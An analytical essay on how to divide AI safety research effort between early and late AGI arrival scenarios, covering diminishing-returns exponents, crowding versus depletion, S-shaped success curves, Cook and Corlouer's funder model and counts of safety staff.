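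Suppose a field has ten problems that each take one researcher-year, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100, all equally valuable. If researchers start with the easiest, the first 10 researcher-years solve ten problems, the next 100 solve ten more, and the last ten problems take another 1,000. Total effort has to grow about tenfold for each equal step in benefit, so returns are logarithmic. With a single problem, the planner expects logarithmic returns because they don't know how hard it is, but in a field the observed returns are logarithmic too.

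Researchers don't know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled the opposite extreme, in which they work on every problem at once with equal effort. He took 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Doubling the work from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4, where logarithmic returns would have halved it. That matches a returns exponent of about 0.5. With 200 problems, which cover more orders of magnitude, the factor was 1.9, almost logarithmic. He suspects that the slower fall is mostly an artefact, because effort in this model becomes more concentrated as the problems run out, while in real fields more work usually opens up more questions.

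The result depends more on the assumption that harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones. Suppose instead that a problem 100 times as hard brings 10 times the benefit. If researchers still solve the easiest problems first, the total benefit grows roughly as the square root of total work, an exponent of 0.5. More generally, if benefit grows as difficulty to the power b, with b between 0 and 1, the returns exponent is about b. Returns should therefore diminish more slowly than logarithmically if the hardest alignment problems matter far more than the easy ones, and faster if the easiest fixes also do the most good.

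The evidence for logarithmic returns comes mainly from fields where effort grew exponentially while results grew linearly. Cotton-Barratt reports that in 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher found this pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. New drug approvals in the United States also grew roughly linearly while research spending grew exponentially. Experience curves, in which each doubling of production cuts a product's cost by about the same percentage, also fit logarithmic returns, but Cotton-Barratt has to assume that effort spent on learning is proportional to production and that each breakthrough cuts costs by a percentage rather than a fixed sum.

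The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because discoveries would also grow in a straight line if they came at a steady rate regardless of the number of scientists, and drug approvals could have slowed because regulators tightened their requirements. A better test would compare periods when effort grew quickly with periods when it grew slowly.

Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the principle on records of nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of contributors with the number of first-rate ones. Logarithmic returns fitted mature periods, but a square-root law fitted the early phases of both disciplines better. The ratio between effort and results also varied a lot between periods. When he measured results by new formulas, theorems and axioms instead of first-rate contributors, returns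 in mathematics were constant or even increasing.

AI safety research is young by these standards, since Cook and Corlouer date the first spending on it to 2005. On Wagner-Döbler's evidence, an exponent of about 0.5 would then be a better guess than the logarithm, at least for now. But Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of first-rate contributors is a doubtful measure of progress, and the results for theorems show that estimates of returns depend heavily on what people count. If safety researchers counted published papers, they could conclude that returns hardly diminish even if the risk from AI had barely changed.

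### Crowding and depletion

Returns can diminish for two reasons that have different consequences for a planner. Crowding happens when so many people work at the same time that they duplicate each other's experiments, wait for the same computers and compete for the same few supervisors. Depletion happens when people have already solved the easiest problems, so the next person has to work on a harder one.

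Suppose the exponent is 0.3 and a field has 100 researcher-years to use within ten years. If returns diminish only through crowding, using all 100 in one year produces 100^0.3, or about 4 units of benefit, while using 10 a year for ten years produces 10 × 10^0.3, or about 20 units. If returns diminish only through depletion, both schedules produce about 4 units. Crowding is therefore a strong reason to spread effort over time. Depletion is instead a reason to spread effort over scenarios, because a problem solved in 2027 is still solved in 2037, and the best remaining opportunity may be a problem that matters only if AI arrives late.

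Crowding can also favour a split between scenarios, because this year's research time can't be saved for a less crowded year. If 100 people working on early arrival would get in each other's way, some of them could work on late arrival now. Moving them would reduce duplicated experiments, but it would not ease a shortage of supervisors or computing power if both groups draw on the same supply.

Later effort also matters less to today's best split if returns diminish because of crowding. In the worked example with logarithmic returns, 75 researcher-years of later work were enough to move all of today's budget to early arrival, but that example assumed depletion, with later workers taking from the same pool of problems. If crowding were the only cause of diminishing returns and each year's results added up, today's best split would stay at 57 to 43 however much other people did later. So the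 case for leaving late arrival to future researchers needs evidence that returns diminish because of depletion.

Economists who study research have tried to separate the two. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review the usual equation, which comes from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures crowding. There is no crowding when λ is 1, but when λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes this year's progress only 1.41 times as fast. The exponent β measures depletion. When β is positive, each further percentage improvement takes more effort as technology advances. Economists usually report the ratio r = λ/β. If a field starts with little technology and spends its effort evenly over a fixed period, the equation implies that the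 final level of technology is proportional to effort raised to the power r. So r acts as the returns exponent if the benefit is proportional to the level of technology.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is the standard reference for the United States economy. Its central estimate of β is about 3.1, assuming λ is 1, which gives an r of about 0.32. Dividing productivity growth from 1948 to 2014 (1.41% a year) by growth in research effort (5.15% a year) gives 0.27. Erdil and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the same data and got about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056 once they excluded negative values of λ.

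These estimates agree with each other, but they can't show how much of the diminishing returns comes from crowding and how much from depletion. Research effort and productivity rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so 66 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and they could not rule out a value of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. Rescher's inference has the same problem.

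Erdil and colleagues, however, cite two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) in which Neves and Sequeira found fairly strong diminishing returns to more research effort and only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas. If safety research resembled the fields in those studies, crowding would be the larger problem. A planner would then have a better reason to spread work over the years than over arrival dates.

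Studies of patents mostly give low exponents too. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from eight earlier analyses. What appears to be the exponent on research input ranges from 0.10 to 0.56, with most estimates between 0.1 and 0.35. However, patents are an awkward measure of research, because a change in patent law can alter the number of patents even if people discover just as much.

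Returns to research can look sharply diminishing or increasing depending on how output is measured. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Measured in doublings, returns have fallen steeply. But over about 45 years, research effort grew by 6 or 7% a year while density grew by about 41%, so density rose roughly as the fifth power of effort. Returns are therefore strongly increasing if the benefit is density itself. According to an OECD essay on the same findings, crop yields have also kept growing only because research effort expanded substantially.

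For safety work, the equivalent question is whether the benefit is proportional to something like the level of safety technology or to its logarithm. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures safety knowledge by how much it lowers the danger. Each additional unit of knowledge halves the monthly probability of catastrophe, whether it was 10% or 0.1%. Halving a 10% risk saves far more lives in expectation than halving a 0.1% risk, so returns diminish in Gan's model even if researchers produce knowledge at a constant rate.

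Economists have had more success where they could measure effort and progress separately. Erdil and colleagues used Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers log every test. Over about a decade, the number of tests per day and the program's efficiency did not move in step, so the researchers could estimate crowding and depletion separately with reasonably small errors. AI safety has no obvious measure as clean as a chess rating. Effort is also hard to count. In a new field, a narrow count of self-described safety researchers will grow much faster than a broad count that includes academics on neighbouring problems, and the faster effort grows for the same results, the lower the estimated return.

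Studies of scientists and research groups address a narrower question: how much money or how many people to put in one place. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) compared individual researchers' funding with their articles and citations, and found that each increase in funding added less output. However, *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) found that German research groups had increasing returns at some sizes and at least constant returns at others. Both results could hold if individual researchers run out of time before research groups run out of useful people to hire. Neither directly measures how fast a whole field uses up its problems, but together they suggest that funding more people and letting small groups grow would help a field avoid crowding.

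### Guesses about AI safety

Among these sources, only Cook gives explicit estimates for AI safety, and they are guesses for the model he built with Corlouer. In the model, the research stock grows each year in proportion to spending to the power 0.3, with a 90% interval of 0.1 to 0.6 for the exponent. Doubling a year's research budget increases that year's progress by 23%, and the best 20% of the spending produces about 60% of the progress. For influence over AI developers, Cook's exponent is 0.2, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.5. It is lower partly because the price of influence varies widely. A community builder might cost $100,000 a year, while a stake in an AI company large enough to affect its decisions might cost $100 million.

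Cook made some of these guesses within minutes and suggests better sources, such as citations, votes on posts on the Alignment Forum (a site where safety researchers discuss their work) and estimates of individual researchers' output.

Cook's exponents also describe crowding, because they apply to spending within one year. The model has a separate setting for depletion, which makes research cheaper or more expensive as the stock of research grows. Cook left this setting at zero for research, with an interval from −1.5 to 1. Besides the effects on talent and training, he was unsure whether a growing field would be held up by a few hard problems or would split its problems so that more people could work at once. For influence, he guessed that each success makes the next one cheaper. So his 0.3 is not the exponent a planner needs to divide effort between scenarios.

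One of Cook and Corlouer's results comes closer. They calculated how well the funder would do with different starting budgets, compared with $4 billion:

| Starting budget | Expected success, compared with $4 billion |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 29% |
| Half | 69% |
| 1.5 times | 122% |
| Ten times | 211% |

Between half and 1.5 times the budget, these figures match an exponent of about 0.5. Returns to the whole budget diminish more slowly than returns to a single year's spending because the funder can avoid much of the crowding by saving money and spending it over many years. Between one and ten times the budget, the exponent drops to about 0.3. All these numbers depend on Cook's guesses, including the S-shaped curve that converts research and influence into a chance of success.

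Gan's model uses a higher exponent but applies it to only part of safety learning. An AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and safety research, which starts with 5%. At that starting share, half of the company's safety progress comes from studying the models it has released, which needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, an exponent of 0.5. Doubling the share to 10% therefore speeds up safety learning by about a fifth, and raising it to 14.8% speeds it up by 36%. Near the starting share, the exponent for safety learning as a whole is 0.25.

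Gan assumed this curve and took some other inputs from the AI Futures Project's risk judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed. He describes the results as a conditional scenario. Like Cook's research setting, his baseline has crowding but no depletion, so the company always learns the same amount from a month of work at a given share of computing power. This assumption suits an 18-month takeoff better than a field that might have 20 years.

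Models of how much society should spend on AI risk in total don't necessarily help estimate the exponent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that a planner maximising social welfare would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even on low estimates of that risk. It gets this figure by comparing a risky future with one in which spending has removed the risk entirely. Solving the whole problem would therefore be worth a great deal, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the problem the next million dollars would solve, which could be very little.

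The small amount spent on safety does not show how fast returns diminish, because the field may have many good projects without funding or few people able to run them. In 2022 Cook and Corlouer thought that funders had too few people to vet proposals and too few large projects with high returns. They expected these shortages to ease as funders started new organisations, which would make returns to spending diminish more slowly in later years. If they were right, a single exponent will not describe the whole period up to a late arrival.

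### If AI systems do some of the research

Automated safety research could change how fast returns diminish just before AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer allow for a final period in which the funder knows that AGI is about six months away. For that period, Cook lowered the research exponent from 0.3 to 0.05, so doubling spending would add less than 4% to progress. He expected the most useful work to take place inside secure facilities, where only a few people would have the necessary information. But he and Corlouer suggest that someone who expects highly capable AI tools by then could set the returns much higher.

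In Gan's baseline scenario, better models make capability research ten times as fast by the end, but a month of safety research at a given share of computing power stays as productive as it was at the start. He finds that a company should do more of its safety research early, relative to what it gives customers, because early knowledge protects against more of the danger still to come. He notes that this conclusion can fail if safety research quickly becomes more productive, as it would if AI systems became good at it.

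AI labour also affects the split between scenarios, even if it is equally available in both. Take the worked example with logarithmic returns, and suppose that before each deadline AI systems add the equivalent of H researcher-years of safety work. The planner now maximises

log(early effort + H) + 0.75 × log(late effort + H)

If H is 100, the early share of today's budget rises from 57% to 71%. If H is 300 or more, all of today's budget should go to early arrival. The AI systems have done the work with the highest returns whether arrival is early or late, so the rest of each curve is nearly straight, and the 100 researcher-years that people add now don't move far enough along it to make preparing for late arrival the better choice.

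This applies only if people and AI systems work on the same pool of problems. Work that AI systems can't do has its own returns curve, where H might be close to zero and the usual case for a mixture holds. Adding more AI labour may also bring diminishing returns. A thousand copies of the same model could all try the same idea first, and experiments on large models need computing power no matter how many AI researchers are available to design them.

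### Which exponents fit

No study here measures the exponent for AI safety research, and the figures from other sources measure different things. Most estimates for a field's total effort fall between logarithmic returns, which behave like an exponent just above zero, and an exponent of about 0.5. Cook's upper limit for a single year's research spending is 0.6. Wagner-Döbler's results for young disciplines and the sensitivity of Cook and Corlouer's funder to its budget both fit an exponent near 0.5, while the productivity data fit one closer to 0.3.

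For exponents up to 0.6, early arrival's share in the worked example only moves from 57% to 67%, and the mixture beats putting everything on early arrival by at least 17%. A mixture is barely worthwhile at an exponent of 0.9, but that would require returns to diminish much more slowly in safety research than in most of the research that economists have studied. That could be true if the hardest problems are also by far the most valuable, or if the field is still so small that it hasn't begun to run out of good projects.

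The exponent matters more to someone who expects AI soon. If early and late arrival are equally likely, and stakes times tractability is still four times as high for early arrival, late arrival should get 20% of the effort under logarithmic returns, 12% with an exponent of 0.3, and 3% with an exponent of 0.6. In a field of 1,000 people, 200 would prepare for late arrival under logarithmic returns, compared with 30 under an exponent of 0.6.

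## When returns rise before they fall

Thirty people preparing for late arrival might be too few to achieve anything. On the returns curves used so far, the first unit of effort does the most good, so even a small share looks worthwhile. But some work does no good until enough people are doing it. The case for a mixture can fail for such work, because its returns rise before they fall.

### When each scenario needs a minimum

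We can treat the 100 researcher-years in the worked example as one unit of effort. For illustration, we assume that work on either scenario has no effect until it reaches 0.6 units, and that work beyond that adds nothing. The weights are still 1 for early arrival and 0.75 for late arrival.

With a budget of 1 unit, the planner can prepare for only one scenario and should choose early arrival, for a benefit of 1. An even split, with 0.5 units for each scenario, achieves nothing, and neither does the 57–43 split that was best under logarithmic returns. With a budget of 1.2 units, the planner can cover both scenarios, and the benefit jumps to 1.75.

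The planner has to compare whole plans here, because comparing marginal returns makes the even split look best when it isn't. At the even split, moving one researcher-year in either direction changes nothing, so the marginal returns are equal (both are zero).

Thresholds also make it risky for people to choose separately. If two funders with 0.5 units each back different scenarios, they achieve nothing, but together they could have prepared for either one. Ord's advice that individuals should specialise and the community should cover every period works only if each period attracts enough people.

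Splitting effort between early and late arrival can still work if other people add effort later or if early work carries over. After spending 0.6 units on early arrival, the planner has 0.4 left, which is below the threshold for late arrival. If other people will add at least 0.2 units before a late arrival, the 0.4 is enough to reach the threshold. If they will add 0.6 or more, they will reach it without the planner's help. If nobody else adds effort, the 0.4 is enough if a third of the early work also counts towards late arrival.

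### The S-shaped curve

Few problems have a threshold as sharp as this. A more realistic curve is S-shaped, with returns that start low, rise as effort grows and then fall. Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*, give vaccination as an example. The first few vaccinations in a town give other people little protection, because many can still pass on the disease. Later ones protect nearly everyone, after which more add little.

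They also cite a study of research spending in 4,274 lines of business. The chance of getting any patent was very low when spending was low, then rose and levelled off as spending increased. This is only moderate evidence for a threshold in research, since firms that spent very little may not have been trying to invent anything.

For a small budget, their rule is simple. Find the amount of money at which a project's average return (its benefit divided by its cost) is highest. If the budget is below that amount for every project, it should all go to whichever project would do the most good with it. In one of their examples, two identical projects each have a chance of success of

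x² / (x² + 2(1 − x)²)

where x is the money spent. With a budget of 0.9, one project would succeed 98% of the time. Two projects with 0.45 each would succeed 25% of the time, for an expected total of only half a success. The best plan backs a single project until the budget reaches 1, divides the money unequally between 1 and about 1.2, and splits it evenly after that.

Fravel, Hildebrand and Travis (2022) proved a related result in *Continuous Equality Knapsack with Probit-Style Objectives* for any number of identical S-curves whose marginal returns rise and then fall symmetrically. There is always a best plan in which each item gets nothing, the maximum, or one common amount in between. A planner with ten possible arrival periods that follow such curves should therefore consider leaving some out rather than giving each a small share.

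Scenarios aren't identical, and the best plan changes more erratically with the budget when their return curves differ. Bobtcheff and colleagues give an example in which one project needs twice as much money as the other and yields 1.8 times the benefit. Small budgets should go to the cheaper project. Between budgets of about 1.24 and 1.63, all the money should go to the more expensive one, and above about 1.71 both projects should get more as the budget grows. If preparing for late arrival were like the more expensive project, a planner could be right to ignore it with a small budget and to work only on it with a somewhat larger one.

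### Which scenario is near the steep part

The S-curve can also describe a scenario's overall chance of going well, which depends on everything people have done to prepare for it. In that case, as with takeover risk earlier, the same work helps most when the chance is near 50%. The next table shows how much the chance would rise from different starting points if the work raised the odds of success by a tenth.

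| Chance of success before the work | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 0.8 |
| 99% | 0.1 |

This curve can support a focus on either early or late arrival. Suppose the chance of success is 1% if AI arrives early and 50% if it arrives late. The work helps 24 times as much in the late scenario, so the planner should focus on late arrival unless early arrival is more than 96% likely. Now suppose the chance of success is 50% if AI arrives early and 90% if it arrives late. The work helps nearly three times as much in the early scenario, so the planner should focus on early arrival if it is more than about 26% likely. Two people with the same timeline distribution could make opposite choices because they disagree about the chance of success in each scenario.

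Safety researchers disagree about where we are on the curve. The most pessimistic think humanity's chances are so low that doubling them would add little. *Success without dignity* argues that things could go many different ways, so marginal effort is most valuable now, and that we aren't "stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve".

Someone who isn't sure which view is right should lean towards the middle of the curve. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 90% chance that success in the early scenario is only 1% likely, and a 10% chance that it is 50% likely. The work would add 0.33 percentage points to the chance of success on average, over three times as much as if the planner were certain of the pessimistic view. Nearly three quarters of that gain comes from the possibility that the pessimistic view is wrong. So a pessimist needs to be very confident before dismissing work on the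 early scenario.

Some pessimists suggest scoring projects by how much they raise the logarithm of the odds of success, which makes progress at the bottom of the curve easier to see. This can encourage people to keep going, but it's a poor way to divide effort between scenarios. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 1.1% gets the same score as raising it from 50% to 52.4%, although the second change does 24 times as much good. This method can also rank gambles wrongly. A plan that is equally likely to leave us with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival gives 0.55% on average. That is better than a certain 0.5%, but the plan's average log odds are worse.

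### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer put an S-shaped curve at the centre of their 2022 model of a single funder. The funder starts with $4 billion, M, which earns interest at a rate r. Each year the funder spends x(R) on research and x(I) on influence over AI developers, so the money changes by

change in M = r × M − x(R) − x(I)

In the model, spending adds to a stock of research, R, and a stock of influence, I, and both lose value over time. The model assumes that competition eventually makes a unit of influence cost 50 times what it cost in 2015.

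The two stocks combine into a single measure of preparedness, S:

S = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

γ is the relative importance of research, and ρ controls how well one stock can replace the other. When ρ is 1, influence can fully replace research. When ρ is very negative, preparedness depends on whichever stock is in shorter supply. The authors set ρ to 0.3 because they think the problem is mainly technical but can't be solved in practice without influencing AI developers.

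The chance that AGI goes well is a logistic function of preparedness, one kind of S-shaped curve:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

The number l sets how steep the curve is, and S₀ is the preparedness at which success is 50% likely. For each year, the model multiplies Q by the probability that AGI arrives that year and by a discount of 2% a year, mostly for other catastrophes that could make the work useless. The sum over all years is the score the funder wants to maximise.

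The best plans spend between 5% and 35% of the funder's capital each year, while Cook and Corlouer estimate that the AI risk community was spending at most 3%. The table shows the average for the rest of the 2020s, or a range where their post gives more than one figure.

| Chance of success if AGI arrived at once | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
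| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The S-curve explains some of this pattern. When the problem is hard, the funder has to spend quickly to get off the flat part of the curve if AGI is probably near, but if AGI is probably far away, it is better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part. In the second case the choice of schedule matters little. With a 2050 median, the best plan for a hard problem beats spending 4% a year by only 1.6%, compared with 39% for a medium problem with a 2030 median.

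The next table gives the scores behind the earlier comparison of starting budgets, plus scores for two much smaller funds. The last column, calculated from those scores, shows the average rise in score for each $400 million added to the budget in the row above.

| Starting money | Score | Gain per extra $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 0.031 | – |
| $40 million | 0.044 | 0.142 |
| $400 million | 0.092 | 0.053 |
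| $2 billion | 0.219 | 0.032 |
| $4 billion | 0.317 | 0.020 |
| $6 billion | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| $40 billion | 0.668 | 0.003 |

The gain falls at every step, even though the success curve steepens at first. This is probably because the first dollars buy much more research and influence than later ones, which outweighs the steepening. The funder can also save a small fund until it is big enough to be useful. An S-shaped link between preparedness and success therefore doesn't imply that returns to money rise at first. But the table covers a whole fund spent in the best possible way, and returns to money aimed at one arrival date could still rise over some range.

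### Betting on one date

A funder who expects AGI soon should save for late arrival only in the rare cases already described. Cook and Corlouer's example shows how extreme those cases are. In it, the median arrival date is 2030, but the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately is only 0.1%, compared with 10% in their medium case. Research can largely replace influence, and the discount for other catastrophes is 0.5% a year instead of 2%.

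The opposite bet is to spend fast in case AGI comes early, even though it is probably far off. This makes sense if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive. Their example assumes a median AGI arrival date of 2050 and a safety problem of medium difficulty. They think this bet deserves more study because it can be made only now.

### Weaknesses of the model

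The model's user has to set about 40 inputs, most of which nobody has measured. Cook and Corlouer also warn that their software doesn't always find the best schedule. The model assumes that spending can't delay AGI. Cook and Corlouer consider its poor handling of outside research the biggest weakness, because the funder's own schedule hardly matters if outsiders do a lot of research.

The estimate of the starting fund is also out of date, because over half of the wealth behind it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed a few weeks after the post came out. Halving the fund would lower the score from 0.317 to 0.219.

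One reader of the EA Forum version, who had built his own model of spending over time, thought the approach was broadly right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. He said that someone who controls only part of it also has to predict how other funders will react, which makes it a much harder problem in game theory. Cook agreed but thought that treating all funders as one was a good enough approximation, because people who work on AI risk share a goal.

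The same reader thought the model contained mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. His example was the lower returns exponent for the last months before AGI, an optional period that Cook calls the "fire alarm". The effect of the lower exponent depends on the unit of money. If the funder spends $1 billion and spending is measured in millions, the lower exponent cuts the result from 1,000^0.3, or 7.9, to 1,000^0.05, or 1.4. If spending is measured in billions, both results are 1 and the period is no less productive than any other.

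Cook replied that the main results assume no spending in this final period, so the mistake doesn't affect them. He planned a later version that would use the same exponent throughout and multiply the result by a constant. But he added that if there will be many good ways to spend money once AGI is clearly close, the main results overestimate how fast a funder should spend now. The results that include a fire alarm, in which the score rises by 36% or 56%, are less reliable.

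Another reader doubted the advice to spend so much faster, because funders would have to accept much worse projects. The model assumes an endless supply of projects that get gradually less useful. In reality the good ones might run out, and a reputation for wasting money could make further spending harmful.

A month after publishing, Cook reran the model with ranges for nearly all the inputs instead of single guesses. The best constant rate was then 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples and called the results preliminary, but they suggest that the higher rates in the table depend on particular combinations of inputs.

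Cook and Corlouer built a second model, in which the funder builds up people, skills and trust and later uses them for urgent work that soon becomes obsolete. The best plan uses at most about 3% of this capacity a year if the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. The urgent work peaks after the most likely arrival date because capacity grows faster than the probability of arrival falls. That seems a risky assumption to rely on, and one reader wondered whether the late peak was a reason to reject the model.

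### A simpler model with slower spending

An earlier EA Forum model, whose labour version put all effort into building capacity until 2050, gives much lower spending rates. In the model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing how much is needed. Humanity survives if the funder has paid for enough research when AGI arrives, and otherwise goes extinct. If the median arrival date is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that. If it is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

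Both models imply that a funder who expects AGI sooner should spend faster, but when the median arrival date is about a decade away or less, the simpler model gives a spending rate of 5% and Cook and Corlouer's gives 25–35%. One reason for the gap is that the funder in the simpler model also values money left over after AGI arrives, which holds back spending. An earlier draft of that model, in which the funder cared only about avoiding extinction, gave much higher rates and sometimes spent everything. The simpler model also leaves out the rising price of influence, which pushes Cook and Corlouer's funder to spend early. Its author says it is wrong in many ways and trusts only its general direction.

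### How uncertainty smooths the curve

A reader raised the S-curve objection in 2014, in a comment on a post by Cotton-Barratt and Ord about how quickly AI might go from roughly human-level to far beyond it. They had argued that safety researchers should generally focus on a fast takeoff, because people would do much less work in total in that case. The reader asked whether this depended on how optimistic one was about solving alignment in each case, since fast and slow takeoffs might sit at different points on an S-shaped curve.

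Cotton-Barratt replied that it did, but that the correction should be modest. None of the arguments about the difficulty of alignment seemed very robust to him, so he thought people should consider a broad range of difficulties. He found an S-curve plausible if the horizontal axis showed effort on a logarithmic scale. In that case, an extra unit of work probably does more good towards the left of the curve than in the middle. To justify an S-curve on an ordinary scale, someone would need to understand the problem very well and have good reason to be confident that they did.

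A curve can be S-shaped on a logarithmic scale even if returns diminish from the start. Suppose the chance of success after x researcher-years is x / (x + 100). On a logarithmic scale this is a symmetric S, which passes 10% at 11 researcher-years, 50% at 100 and 90% at 900. But one more researcher-year adds 0.81 percentage points when success is 10% likely and 0.25 points when it is 50% likely. With a steeper curve, such as x² / (x² + 100²), going from 10% to 90% takes only nine times as much work. Returns then rise until success is 25% likely, at 58 researcher-years, before they fall.

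To examine how uncertain a planner must be before a mixture is best, the table shows the expected benefit of two plans for the budget of 100 researcher-years. The planner is now unsure of the threshold, previously set at 60 researcher-years, and considers every doubling within a certain range equally likely.

| Work needed in each scenario (researcher-years) | All on early arrival | 57–43 split |
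|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 30 to 120 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 20 to 180 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 6 to 600 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 to 6,000 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

The two plans are about equal when the threshold could be three times higher or lower than the central guess. The Global Priorities Project's test for logarithmic returns requires far more uncertainty, a range of about 2,200-fold. Hardly anyone could claim to know the difficulty of alignment to within a factor of three, so Cotton-Barratt's answer holds up well for the field as a whole.

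The result depends mainly on the lowest amount of work that might be enough. With these weights, splitting the work between scenarios is better if the total available is more than about five times that amount. A field with 300 researcher-years that can be used before an early arrival should split them if 60 or fewer might be enough in each scenario. A group with only 20 researcher-years should put them all into one scenario unless four might be enough.

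Known thresholds still matter when difficulty is uncertain. For example, a team designing and testing a way to check compliance with an AI treaty might know that it needs 15 engineers and three years. Ten engineers might produce nothing that either government would trust, and moving five of them to another scenario would worsen the shortage.

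## How the best split changes as the field grows

Most people deciding whether to prepare for early or late AI arrival control only a small part of the field's effort. Their best choice depends on what others are already doing, so it can change as the field gains people and money.

### One contributor at a time

In the worked example with logarithmic returns, weights of 1 for early arrival and 0.75 for late arrival, and no later effort or carry-over, suppose others have put 80 units of effort into early arrival and 20 into late arrival. A newcomer has 10 units to add. One more unit raises the expected benefit by about 0.0125 (1/80) on early arrival and about 0.0375 (0.75/20) on late arrival. The newcomer should put all 10 units into late arrival, because even after the tenth, another unit there would add about 0.025, twice as much as on early arrival. If the others had split their effort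 40–60, the newcomer should put all 10 into early arrival, because the gain from another unit there would fall from 0.025 to 0.02 but stay above the 0.0125 from late arrival.

So the field can need a mixture even though each newcomer with ten units should pick one scenario. Ten units are too few to equalize the marginal returns, which would take 40 in either case. Someone with 50 units who joined the field at 80–20 should put 40 into late arrival and split the last 10 about 6–4 between early and late.

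If the field is already at its best split of 57–43, a newcomer with 10 units would do only slightly better by dividing them too. Putting all 10 into work on early arrival wastes the equivalent of about a third of a unit, and putting them all into work on late arrival wastes about 0.6 units. Most people would lose more than that by working on two things at once.

A person's own skills can outweigh the state of the field. In the 80–20 case, a newcomer who gets about 2.8 times as much done on early arrival as on late arrival would do equally well working on either. Anyone with a bigger advantage should work on early arrival, even though the field already puts too much effort into it.

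The rule can go wrong when many people follow it at once. Suppose ten newcomers with 10 units each see the 80–20 split and all choose late arrival. The field ends up at 80–120, when the best split of 200 units is 114–86, which wastes the equivalent of about 12 units. If they chose in turn, each knowing what the others had done, the first four would pick late arrival and the other six would alternate, for a final split of 110–90. Taking turns works only if people know how the field divides its effort now, and the counts of people and money below are not broken down by arrival date.

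### A growing budget

A small field calls for a curve that starts less steeply than the logarithmic one:

benefit = weight × log(1 + effort)

The marginal return is then the weight divided by (1 + effort). One unit of effort is the amount of work needed to halve the initial marginal return. That might be ten researcher-years or a thousand.

With the same weights as before, the whole budget B should go to early arrival until B reaches 1/3. At that point, the marginal return on early work has dropped from 1 to 0.75, which is the return on the first unit of late work. For larger budgets, the best amount for early arrival is (B + 0.25)/1.75. The last column of the table assumes that early arrival can use at most 3 units.

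| Total budget B | Early share | Early share if early arrival can use at most 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | 62% | 62% |
| 10 | 59% | 30% |
| 100 | 57% | 3% |

In the middle column, every unit beyond the first third is split 57–43. The early share falls only because the first third, which went entirely to early arrival, becomes a smaller part of the total.

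If returns are purely logarithmic, growth in the field doesn't by itself change the best split, because doubling the effort on both scenarios halves both marginal returns and leaves them equal. The same is true of any fixed returns exponent.

Growth can also shift the best split towards early arrival. If early arrival has only a 10% chance, the weights are 0.4 for early arrival and 0.9 for late, and a small field should work entirely on late arrival. Once the budget passes 1.25, early arrival should get some of it, and that share rises towards 31% as the budget grows.

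A limit on how much effort early-arrival work can use affects the best split much more than the shape of the curve near zero does. In the last column, the limit starts to matter at a budget of 5, and every unit after that goes to late arrival. The case for shifting towards late arrival as the field grows therefore depends mainly on whether early-arrival work is close to such a limit.

### The size of the field now

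In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations that specialise in AI safety, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on governance, advocacy and similar work. The comparable figure for 2022 was about 400, which implies growth of about 40% a year, though part of the increase comes from more thorough counting. At the same rate, the total would be about 1,600 by late 2026.

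Counts like these depend on who qualifies. The figure of 1,100 includes only about 25 people at OpenAI. Olson (2026) made her own rough count in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. University researchers are even harder to count. Safety papers rose from about 1.5% of those accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2023 to about 6% in 2025, and most now come from people with no visible tie to a safety organisation or funder.

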